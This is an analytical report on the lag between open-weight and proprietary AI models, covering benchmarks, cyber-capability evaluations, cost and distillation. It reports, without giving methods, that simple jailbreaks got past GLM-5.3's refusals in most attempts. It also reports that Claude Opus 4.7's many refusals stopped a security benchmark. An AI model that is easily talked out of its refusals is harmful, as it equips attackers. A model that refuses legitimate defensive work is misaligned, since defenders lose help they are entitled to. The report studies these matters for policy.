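CAISI combines the results with the item response formula that Epoch AI uses, but applies it to single tasks instead of whole benchmarks and gives every task the same slope. It then converts capability into points, with 400 points multiplying the odds of solving a task by ten. Take a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time. The published scores imply these chances for the other models:

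| Model | Points | Chance of solving the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | 43% |

To turn points into months, CAISI looks for an American model at about the same level. For V4 Pro that was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also fits straight lines to the record-setting American and Chinese models, and the American line is also roughly eight months ahead.

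The margin of error in V4 Pro's score adds only about a month of uncertainty either way. The score is 800 points, plus or minus 28, and the frontier gained about 200 points in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6.

The choice of tests matters much more. On the tests that DeepSeek selected for its own technical report, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI's own results show where the other six months come from. V4 Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6 on the olympiad-style science test and all three mathematics tests, and came within a point on GPQA Diamond. It was 5 points behind on SWE-bench Verified. The large gaps were on three tests that DeepSeek had not reported:

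| Test | Skill | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking puzzles | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | rewriting programs in another language | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | abstract reasoning | 63% | 46% |

CAISI weights its five fields equally. Of the evaluation's nine tests, CTF-Archive-Diamond is the only one for hacking, ARC-AGI-2 is the only one for abstract reasoning, and PortBench is one of two for software. If each field's weight is split equally among its tests, the three tests in the table carry half the total weight. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's 32% score on the hacking puzzles from a sample of them.

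CAISI has good answers to the charge that it picked tests on which a Chinese model would do badly. It chose the tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, which makes a faulty setup unlikely. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 questions are not public, so developers cannot easily train on them. But a set of tests fixed in advance may still be unrepresentative, and outsiders cannot inspect PortBench to judge whether it tests programming fairly. DeepSeek had an obvious interest in choosing tests that made its model look good, and CAISI's figure is more believable than DeepSeek's. Still, someone who mainly wants help with school mathematics would find V4 Pro much less than eight months behind the frontier.

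The longer lags that Ihle found on private tests in *How far behind are open models* also support CAISI's figure.

### Later assessments: GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) followed on 8 July. It placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability, a lag of about six months, and with Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking, a lag of about four months.

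GLM-5.2's six-month lag is not directly comparable with V4 Pro's eight-month lag, because CAISI had changed the tests. Its results table for GLM-5.2 has no test of abstract reasoning, which had been one of V4 Pro's weakest fields. The table includes three mathematics tests on which every listed model scored at least 95%, so those tests do little to distinguish the models.

Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 42%, slightly less than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

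UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, a few days before its weights came out (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two best proprietary models finished in six and seven.

The institutes also used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test of how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The best models achieved the most serious outcome, full control over what the target program runs, in about 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did.

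The joint assessment gives no lag in months, but other results give a rough lower limit. GPT-5.5 scored 41% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July tests, above Kimi K3's 32%, so a proprietary model had passed Kimi K3's score by 23 April at the latest. Kimi K3 was therefore at least 95 days behind on this test when its weights came out on 27 July. The lag could be a good deal longer, since some earlier model may have reached 32% first. Raschka puts Kimi K3's lag in general ability at 95 days. Kimi K3's overall hacking score is also less certain than those of other models because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

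The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives one possible reason for a larger gap in hacking. If developers train open-weight models partly on the answers of proprietary ones, they cannot copy answers that the proprietary service refuses to give.

The newest result is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka put 93 days behind. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) appeared on 8 December, five days after his post. On three of AISI's new ranges, which have stronger security, Kimi did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5. Neither model completed the hardest range. Moonshot published Kimi's weights 148 days after Mythos 5 launched on 9 June, and AISI concluded that the gap had stayed about the same since July.

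### Epoch's results for hacking and furniture

Epoch AI has a version of its capabilities index built from hacking tests alone. Barry and a colleague, Jaeho Lee, used it in October to estimate that open-weight models trailed by six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave the scores behind the estimate:

| Model | Released (2026) | Score on Epoch's cyber index |
|---|---|---|
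| GPT-5.4 | March | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (best open-weight) | August | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | by October | 171 |

GLM-5.3 scores between a model from March and one from April, which were about seven and six months old by mid-October, so the six to seven months measure the lag at that time. Raschka's procedure would count the days from the release of GPT-5.5, the first public model to score above GLM-5.3, to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. If Z.ai published the weights at the end of August, that lag was 130 days, a little over four months. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests, and the two-point gap between GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.5 is small enough for that to matter.

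A similar lag appeared in a skill unrelated to security. Epoch AI tested whether models could reason about the assembly of IKEA furniture from 60 photographs of three builds. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. At that average pace, seven months amount to about 36 percentage points, a difference that a buyer who needed this skill would notice. But the test is small. If each photograph counts as one question, chance alone could easily move a score by five points, or about a month of progress.

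### Why most of these lags are longer than Raschka's

Raschka's lags at release run from 64 to 175 days, or about two to six months. The skill tests give about four to eight. They measure different abilities, but they also cover different models on different dates, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 help to separate these causes because several groups tested both. All the lags below run to about the time of each model's release:

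| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, in yaroslavvb's count | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| Narrow cyber tasks, AISI | 5 months | 4 months |
| Hacking scale, CAISI | no match given | 4 months |
| Overall scale, CAISI | 8 months | 6 months |
| Simulated network, AISI | more than 7 months | just under 7 months |

Each column follows one model from one release date, so most of the variation within a column comes from the tests. A little comes from the matching rules, since the two institutes look for a model of similar ability and yaroslavvb looks for the first one at the same level. DeepSeek V4 Pro is between two and eight months behind, depending on the test. That range is wider than the range across Raschka's five releases, which came out over more than two years.

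Hacking does not always have the longest lag. GLM-5.2, for example, is further behind on CAISI's overall scale than on its hacking scale. The long lags come mostly from private tests and long tasks that a model has to do alone, whatever the subject, while the short ones come from well-known public tests.

Raschka discusses neither of these models, and including them might have changed his range. Kimi K3.1 Pro appears both on his scale and in the hacking tests. When its weights came out, it was 64 days behind in general ability and 148 days behind on AISI's new ranges. AISI's match is looser than Raschka's, and Kimi may be somewhat better than Mythos 5 at hacking, so 148 days is probably close to the longest plausible lag. Even a lag of 100 days would be well over the 64 days for general ability.

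Much of the difference between Epoch's estimate of six to seven months for hacking and Raschka's 93 days comes from timing. Epoch published its estimate on 16 October, before Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Kimi K3 was still the best open-weight model on the Progress Index that day, the general lag was 176 days. Counting from GPT-5.5 on Epoch's cyber index gives the same figure for hacking. The general lag fell when Moonshot released the new Kimi weights, and the hacking lag may have fallen too, since AISI calls Kimi K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5.

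Most of the 2026 evidence fits a lag of four to five months in hacking ability at the time an open-weight model is released. That is one or two months longer than Raschka's typical figure for the leading open-weight releases, and about the same as the four months Epoch finds for general ability.

### The preparation period

AISI describes the gap in hacking ability as time for defenders to prepare. They can use the stronger proprietary models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model with the same ability and run it unsupervised.

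How long defenders have to prepare depends on who they are. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A hospital or small software company outside the project had to wait for a public model. Even then, it might not get the model's full ability, because services such as Claude Fable 5 pass security questions to an older model.

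Fasano and colleagues consider that head start over. They wrote in September that models with similar abilities had arrived, and named GLM-5.3. If its weights came out at the end of August, the selected defenders had 146 days. Epoch's cyber index puts GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview, so by that measure the period had not quite ended in October. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to stress the danger of a rival's free model. In simulations run by Irregular, an independent security firm, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but it was still behind the leading models.

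An open-weight developer can also give defenders more time. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is short compared with a four-month lag, but it lets the partners work with the same model that attackers will soon get.

On 16 October, the current lag stood at 176 days: GPT-5.5 had been on sale for that long, and no open-weight model on Epoch's index had reached its score. Defenders had therefore had at least 176 days to prepare for a downloadable model at that level, but the index could not show how much more time they would have.

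Defenders also need time after they find a flaw. Software makers have to write a repair, publish it and get it onto people's machines, and a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested the interval between publication and delivery, called the patch gap, with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox browser. The model worked out usable attacks from repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, and did so for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Even if defenders find thousands of flaws during the preparation period, they gain little from those whose repairs haven't reached users by the end of it.

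### Whether downloadable models help attackers more

One argument that attackers gain more is that open-weight models have weaker safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get past GLM-5.3's refusals in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but none of the tasks that asked it to develop an attack without saying why. Better refusals would help only to a limited extent, because anyone who runs the model can remove them.

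Price may matter as much. AISI paid about $85 for a full-length run on a simulated network with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It estimated that such a run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, a criminal could make about 70 with V4 Pro, although each would be less likely to work.

Attackers can also adapt faster than defenders, according to Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he argues that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do. If he is right, giving both the same tool on the same day helps the gang first.

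Defenders need these tools too, and safeguards on proprietary models can block their work. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many requests that SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark. A security team examining its own network would send many of the same requests. An open-weight model also lets such a team keep records of its network's weaknesses on its own machines. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated. Even Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can benefit defenders.

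There is still little evidence from actual attacks. Sceptics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* pointed out that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and went on sale without a catastrophe. But OpenAI could supervise how people used GPT-5.5, so its launch is little evidence about an equally strong model that anyone can download.

GLM-5.3 was a better test. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, recalls writing in early autumn that little had visibly changed more than a month after the model's weights were released. He had concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". Lambert still largely holds his view, but says he is nervous about it and that "fine" may be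 the wrong word for an expensive and difficult adjustment.

The October disclosures do not settle the argument, because a rise in reported flaws can mean that defenders are finding them sooner, and a count of reports does not show whether people used open-weight or proprietary models. Lambert also notes that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To exploit the Firefox flaws, for example, an attacker would still have to get people to visit a website built to exploit them.

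The balance probably depends on how quickly a system's owner can repair it. A large technology company that updates its software every day can use a new open-weight model almost as soon as an attacker can. A hospital with old equipment and a small technical staff benefits more from the months before the weights come out than from access to the model afterwards.

### When an open-weight model could repeat a cryptography discovery

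Raschka began his count after the week's news of AI discoveries in cryptography. Even if the 93 days are exactly right, adding them to the date of those announcements does not show that a downloadable model will make the same discoveries in early March 2027.

The count starts only when a model as strong as Anthropic's unreleased ones goes on sale. If that takes three months, and an open-weight model takes another five to match it, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did with Mythos 5, the total is eight months. It could be less, because open-weight developers can improve their own models without waiting for Anthropic to release anything.

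A general score is also weak evidence of how well a model can do research in one branch of mathematics. AISI's narrow tasks include cryptography, but whoever wrote those tasks knows they have solutions. Research requires people who can choose a promising problem and specialists who can tell a correct result from a convincing mistake, and downloading a model doesn't provide that expertise.

Money for computing matters too, and it can partly make up for a weaker model. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack in one run out of ten. If that is its true success rate and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in n runs is:

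1 − 0.9^n

A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 independent runs. A model that succeeds six times in ten needs only three runs to reach the same chance. A group with enough money and time could therefore use an open-weight model for tasks that others can do reliably only with a proprietary one, and might do so well before the two models' average scores are level. This works best when success is easy to recognise, as it is when an attack on a network gets through. Repeated runs don't help if the model has no chance of succeeding, which may be true of a weaker model on a hard research problem.

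An attacker may not need to repeat the discovery. GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox because Mozilla's repairs pointed to the flaws, and working from those repairs is much easier than finding the flaws unaided. Similarly, once someone publishes a weakness in a widely used encryption method, a model only has to understand the description and turn it into a working program. For that kind of misuse, when the details become public may matter more than when an open-weight model catches up.

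## What public scores leave out

Raschka could not chart models that nobody outside the developer can use, such as those behind Anthropic's cryptography results. He also had to accept each score as reported, whether or not the developer had prepared its model for the test, and he did not account for what models cost to run. Counting unreleased models would lengthen the lag, and correcting for test preparation probably would too. Accounting for cost and hardware can lengthen or shorten it.

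### Models that companies have not released

Raschka writes at the end of his post, "Labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models." They almost certainly did, since a company has to finish a model before it can test and sell it, but it is harder to say how much earlier.

Let d be the number of days between a laboratory first having a model with a given score and the public first being able to use a proprietary model with that score. Then:

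lag behind private models = lag at release + d

SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic released Fable 5 at most about 114 days after the underlying model finished training. Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka matched to Fable 5, came out 175 days after Fable 5's release, and so up to about 289 days, or nine and a half months, after the end of its training. The gap could be larger if another company had an equally good model before Anthropic did. OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4, so the delay between training and release has varied a lot.

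Open-weight developers also finish their models some time before anyone can download them. If a developer has had its model for e days when the weights come out, then:

lag between laboratories = lag at release + d − e

For Kimi K3.1 Pro, e was at least 12 days, because Moonshot sold access to the model for that long before publishing the weights. Outsiders don't know how long the company had the model before it began selling access. If d and e are equal, 64 days is the right figure for comparing what Anthropic and Moonshot could build. The time before a downloadable model could repeat a laboratory's discovery is 64 days plus d, regardless of e.

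At the leading American companies, d may well be growing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that both companies have private models far more powerful than anything they sell, and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. More than two dozen unnamed people described the internal debates, but nobody can calculate d from a description like "far more powerful". Firmer evidence comes from mathematics, where an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. The proof shows how good the model is at mathematics, but Raschka can't use it to place the model on a general scale.

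OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Postponing a release increases d by the length of the delay, but postponing training doesn't change d because it moves the private and public dates together.

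Some people at the companies want to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If every company did so, Raschka's stepped line would stay at 368. Once an open-weight model passed that level, his procedure would find no proprietary match, and the measured lag would disappear even if the private models were far ahead. Mills also describes a middle course, in which companies sell products for science or mathematics without giving customers general access to the underlying model. An analyst would then have to decide whether to count that model as part of the public frontier.

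Epoch AI gives safety, commercial and competitive reasons for holding models back. The commercial reasons also apply to companies that publish weights. When Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, customers could use it only through a service. Epoch's table gives it 155.1 points, about five more than GLM-5.1, the best open-weight model in the table at the time. By Raschka's rule, GLM-5.1 was 244 days behind the frontier on that day. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the first proprietary model to match it would have been Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 February, and the open-weight lag would have dropped by about six months, to 62 days.

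### Preparing for the test

A developer can raise a model's score without making the model much more useful. The crudest way is to train it on the test's own questions. This contamination can also happen by accident when the questions circulate online. A subtler way is to train it on many similar tasks. The lag depends only on the models' order, so it stays the same if all developers gain equally from such training. The measured lag is too short only if open-weight developers gain more than others.

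A small score gain from test preparation could make the measured lag much shorter. If 14 of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337 points had come from test preparation, and proprietary models had gained none that way, its corrected score would be 323. That score would match Fable 5 instead of Fable 5.1, and the lag at release would be 148 days instead of 64.

Lambert presumes in his newsletter, Interconnects, that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American companies do, because they want to always look close behind. But he calls it naive to explain their results by this focus alone, and considers the models genuinely strong.

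Private questions make a test harder to prepare for. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the private share of its Intelligence Index to 40%, to prevent gaming, it said. Version 5 raised the share to 60% in October, and the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. By 4 December Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the top score to 65, putting Kimi 19 points behind, although EconoTimes still reported a gap of 11 to 12 points that day. This second increase came from a new model, so it isn't evidence about tuning to public questions.

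The announcement of version 5 by Artificial Analysis gives open-weight results for five of the nine tests:

| Test | Weight | Best proprietary score | Open-weight score | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond (academic questions) | 10% | 68% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 37% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | no |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 15% | 63% (GPT-6 Astra) | 34% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | no |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 10% | 72% (GPT-6 Astra) | 45% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | yes |
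| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | 15% | 46% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 28% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line jobs) | 10% | below 67% | 67% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | no |

The last column is partly inferred. Artificial Analysis describes four tests as private or held-out: the two marked "yes", its own office-work test AA-Briefcase, and its knowledge test AA-Omniscience. Together they carry 55% of the weight. The remaining 5% of the private share is less than the weight of any of the three tests marked "no".

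Kimi's one win is on a test outside the private share, as one would expect if Moonshot had tuned the model to public tests, but its two largest losses are also on tests outside that share. Kimi trails Opus 5.5 by 31 points on HLE-Diamond and by 25 on Terminal-Bench-Science, where Opus scored 59%. After weighting, those two differences make up about 7 of the 12 points in the overall gap. Terminal-Bench-Science may be so new that developers had little time to prepare for it, which would make it much like a private test. That explanation does not fit HLE-Diamond, because its questions come from an exam that developers have known for well over a year.

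The tasks also became harder, which can widen a gap without any tuning. For example, Artificial Analysis leaves the 30 easiest CritPt problems out of the score. GPT-6 Astra leads Kimi by 27 points on the other 40. If both models also solved those 30, the gap on all 70 would be 15 points.

Strict grading has a similar effect on long tasks. In Terminal-Bench-Science, a model gets credit only if its work passes every check. If a task has ten steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, will complete 0.95^10, or about 60%, of such tasks. At 90% per step, it will complete only about 35%. A 5-point difference per step becomes a 25-point difference in completed tasks, even though neither model has seen the questions before.

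Before version 5 came out, Moonshot AI reported that Kimi scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Artificial Analysis measured 67%, so Moonshot did not exaggerate the score.

Comparing public and private tests of the same skill is more informative, because the difficulty of the subject matters less. When Amazon released Ergo, it published scores on DeepSWE, a common software benchmark, and on software tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of training:

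| Model | DeepSWE | Amazon's held-out tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | 77.9 | 58.6 | −19.3 |
| Amazon Ergo (open-weight) | 74.2 | 65.4 | −8.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.3 | 85.3 | +14.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2 | 80.8 | +9.6 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 69.5 | 44.3 | −25.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.2 | 55.3 | −13.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.1 | 40.8 | −19.3 |

The ranking changes on the held-out tasks, and the lag would change too. Kimi is ahead of every proprietary model in the table on DeepSWE but 27 points behind Opus 5.5 on the held-out tasks. GLM-5.3 was level with GPT-5.5 on the public test but 11 points behind it on the private one.

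But Claude Opus 4.8, a proprietary model, loses exactly as much as Kimi. Only the newest proprietary models lose less, so they may simply be better at unfamiliar work. Amazon also chose the private tasks, and its own model did best on them among the open-weight models.

On Ihle's 17 tests, open models lag by four to six months on public questions and eight to ten on private ones, which suggests that public tests understate the lag by about four months. That estimate is probably too high. *How far behind are open models* notes that the private group includes FrontierMath, a mathematics test to which OpenAI had access, and ARC-AGI, whose questions have passed through companies' services. Contamination of these tests would favour proprietary models and make the lag look too long.

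Evidence from everyday use is scarcer. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, reported Kimi K3.1 Pro's rank on Agent Arena, which scores models on long tasks that people give them, using users' confirmations, complaints and corrections, as well as failed commands. After more than 17,500 sessions, Kimi ranked first among open-weight models but 13th overall. Two weeks earlier, it had ranked second on the Intelligence Index, behind only Opus 5.5. Some of the twelve entries above it on Agent Arena may be the same few models at different settings, but its lower rank there is consistent with benchmarks somewhat overstating its ability.

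### Removing the suspect tests

When Zhu removed the benchmarks suspected of contamination from a capability scale, the models stayed in nearly the same order, but the gaps between them changed. Ten benchmarks link the older and newer models on that scale. The data allowed Zhu to test nine of them, and on six, models from some years scored better or worse than their general ability would predict. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between models from different years.

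Zhu's estimate of how fast AI prices fall depends on the spacing between models. A November revision lowered the main estimate from 0.73 to 0.51 log points a year because the final month's prices had come from a different kind of source. Removing the six benchmarks more than halves the estimate under two of Zhu's three ways of handling measurement error. Under the third, the one Zhu chose in advance, the change is smaller and could be zero.

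The rankings with and without the six benchmarks agreed at 0.998, which sounds near-perfect, but with 496 models it leaves room for a good deal of movement. If x is the number of places a model moves, the usual formula for agreement between rankings gives:

0.998 = 1 − 6 × Σx² / (496 × (496² − 1))

The squared moves add up to about 40,700, or 82 per model, so a typical model moves about nine places. A leading open-weight model that fell nine places could easily end up below the proprietary model it had matched. Moves at the top are probably smaller, because Zhu's margin of error is less than half as large for the strongest fifth of models as for the weakest fifth.

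This slightly supports the lag as a measure, since it depends only on the order of the models, but it casts doubt on the 31-point gap between Kimi and Fable 5.2. But Zhu did not test whether open-weight models dropped more than proprietary ones, and the remaining benchmarks may also be contaminated. Judging by Ihle's and Amazon's tests, preparation for public tests shortens the measured lag by zero to four months.

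### What an equal score costs

Raschka treats Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 as level, but Fable costs far more to run. At maximum effort, Fable 5.1 cost $13.04 per task on version 5 of the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives $2.11 per task for Kimi on the previous version. The two versions use different tasks, so the ratio of about six to one is rough.

A buyer on a budget might ask when the public could first get Kimi's score at Kimi's price. If c is the most the buyer will pay per task, the count starts from:

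t∗(s, c) = the first day a public proprietary model scored at least s at a cost of c or less

A price limit can only rule models out, so it can't make this date earlier than t∗(s) or the lag longer. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 on version 5, nine points more than Kimi, and cost $1.27 per task. It was on sale by 23 October, when Willison noted that its price per token, the fragment of text by which companies bill, was the same as Kimi's. If Sol also outscores Kimi on the Progress Index, a buyer with a limit of $2.11 would have seen a lag of 12 to 64 days at release.

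Sol can cost less per task than Kimi at the same price per token because some models write much more than others. Kimi produced 150 million tokens over the whole index, against a median of 87 million for comparable models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in July that Kimi K3 also took about 2.5 times as long per task as Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase.

Open-weight models near the frontier are not always much cheaper than proprietary ones. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Kimi K3 at $0.94 per task, close to the $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.2 cost $0.32 and DeepSeek V4 Pro $0.04, but both were weaker. Buyers who chose an open-weight model for its price were therefore often getting one further behind the frontier than the best open-weight model.

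Effort settings also complicate the comparison, and they matter more on version 5 than on the previous version. Between low and maximum effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5 now gains 29 points, up from 20, and GPT-6.1 Sol gains 20, up from 10. Claude Opus 5.5 costs only $0.98 per task at low effort, but at that setting it scores below Kimi's best result.

### The machines an open-weight model needs

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, about seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. 问舟 points out that they would fill 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or 1.4 terabytes if compressed to half a byte each. Just holding the compressed version in memory would take 44 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. TechNode reported that the model uses only about 104 billion weights at a time. This saves computation but not memory, because the next fragment of text may need different weights. For Kimi K3, which is the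 same size, Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*.

An analyst could count only the open-weight models that a given user can run. Leaving out the largest models cannot raise the best open-weight score, so the lag can only stay the same or grow. In Mozilla's survey, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top, so for a small company with a single server the lag is probably well over 93 days.

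The type of chip matters as well as the number. Huawei has announced support for Kimi K3.1 Pro on its chips. Ergo is smaller, with 1.1 trillion weights, but Amazon optimised it for its own chips. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's view that it is unclear how easily other companies will be able to run Ergo at first.

Most people who want to use such large models therefore rely on someone else's servers. Even Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, offers Kimi K3 only through its cloud service. Quality then depends on the host. Epoch AI ran the same science test on GLM-4.6 through 15 hosting companies, and The Decoder reported accuracy of around 80% at the best and below 40% at the worst. Some hosts cut answers short or passed on the wrong settings. Such faults can make an open-weight model look worse in tests than it is,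 and they also affect paying customers. Epoch found that hosts tended to serve newer models worse than established ones, so in the first weeks after a release, a customer of a careless host may get results far below the score that Raschka counts.

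## Why open-weight models follow within months

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as two of China's open-weight developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai), combined, and OpenAI outspent them by even more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) starts from this imbalance. Epoch AI found the best open-weight models only about four months behind in early 2026, a surprisingly small gap given that more computing power has reliably produced better models for a decade.

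### How much of the shortage developers must make up

Staying four months behind takes less computing power than drawing level, and a rough calculation shows how much less. Let G be the factor by which the frontier's effective computing power grows each year, counting both extra chips and methods that get more out of each chip. A developer with 1/C of the frontier's computing power, who can stretch it by a factor of E, trails by:

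lag in months = 12 × ln(C / E) / ln(G)

If C and G are both 10 and the developer has no advantage (E = 1), the lag is 12 months. To cut the lag to four months, the developer needs an E of about 4.6. The required E is 5.8 if the frontier grows fivefold a year (G = 5) and 3.7 if it grows twentyfold (G = 20). These growth rates are assumptions, but across this range the developer has to make up a factor of about four to six rather than the full ten.

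The difference in spending on research and training may be less than tenfold, because the tenfold figure covers all spending on computing power, including serving customers. In July, Florian Brand pointed out to Lambert in *Open models recap* that Chinese developers have far fewer paying customers, which leaves more of their chips free for research and training.

Epoch AI considers three ways developers can do more with limited compute: inventing better methods, copying other companies' methods, and training on the output of those companies' models. Each one narrows the gap only if it helps developers with less compute more than those with more.

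### Inventing and copying methods

A company short of chips has good reason to try risky ways of using fewer. DeepSeek has invented well-known methods for saving memory and for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards its successes. But Epoch AI doubts that poorer developers invent faster overall. Testing ideas takes computing power, and some of the best ideas save more in large training runs than in small ones. Richer companies can also outbid poorer ones for staff. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

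Copying is easier than inventing because methods spread through papers, gossip and researchers who change jobs, and rivals can see from a successful product which approach is worth the effort. Several companies had reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computation used for o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months and with little public information. The team's version scored about 80% on a standard measure, compared with 90% for the original.

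Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference either. Richer companies copy too, especially from rivals that publish their weights, and researchers move in both directions. A company that copies also has to work out which methods matter and then run its own training, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently cannot copy everything.

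These are good reasons to think that copying alone won't put open-weight developers in the lead, but they cast less doubt on whether it keeps them close. A developer that needs a few months to learn of a method and train a model with it will trail by a few months, roughly the lag that Raschka measured.

### Distillation step by step

Epoch AI considers the third way, distillation, the most convincing explanation. A developer who wants to distil another company's model would typically:

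1. Collect many tasks, such as programming problems.
2. Send them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and record its answers. If possible, also record its reasoning (the text it writes while working towards an answer) and the commands it gives to other programs.
3. Throw away bad answers, such as programs that fail their tests.
4. Train the weaker model, the student, to predict the recorded text one fragment at a time.
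5. Continue with reinforcement learning, so that the student also learns from its own attempts.

In distillation as originally defined, the student model learns from the teacher model's probabilities for every possible next fragment of text. If the teacher gives three fragments chances of 70%, 20% and 10%, a student with access to the probabilities learns all three numbers, while a student with only the teacher's text learns just which fragment the teacher picked. Outsiders usually have only the text, so their models learn less from each example.

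They may not need many examples. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models using about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or four billion tokens in all. The results, which Epoch AI reproduces, also show how much depends on the size of the student:

| Model | Weights used at a time | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
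| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
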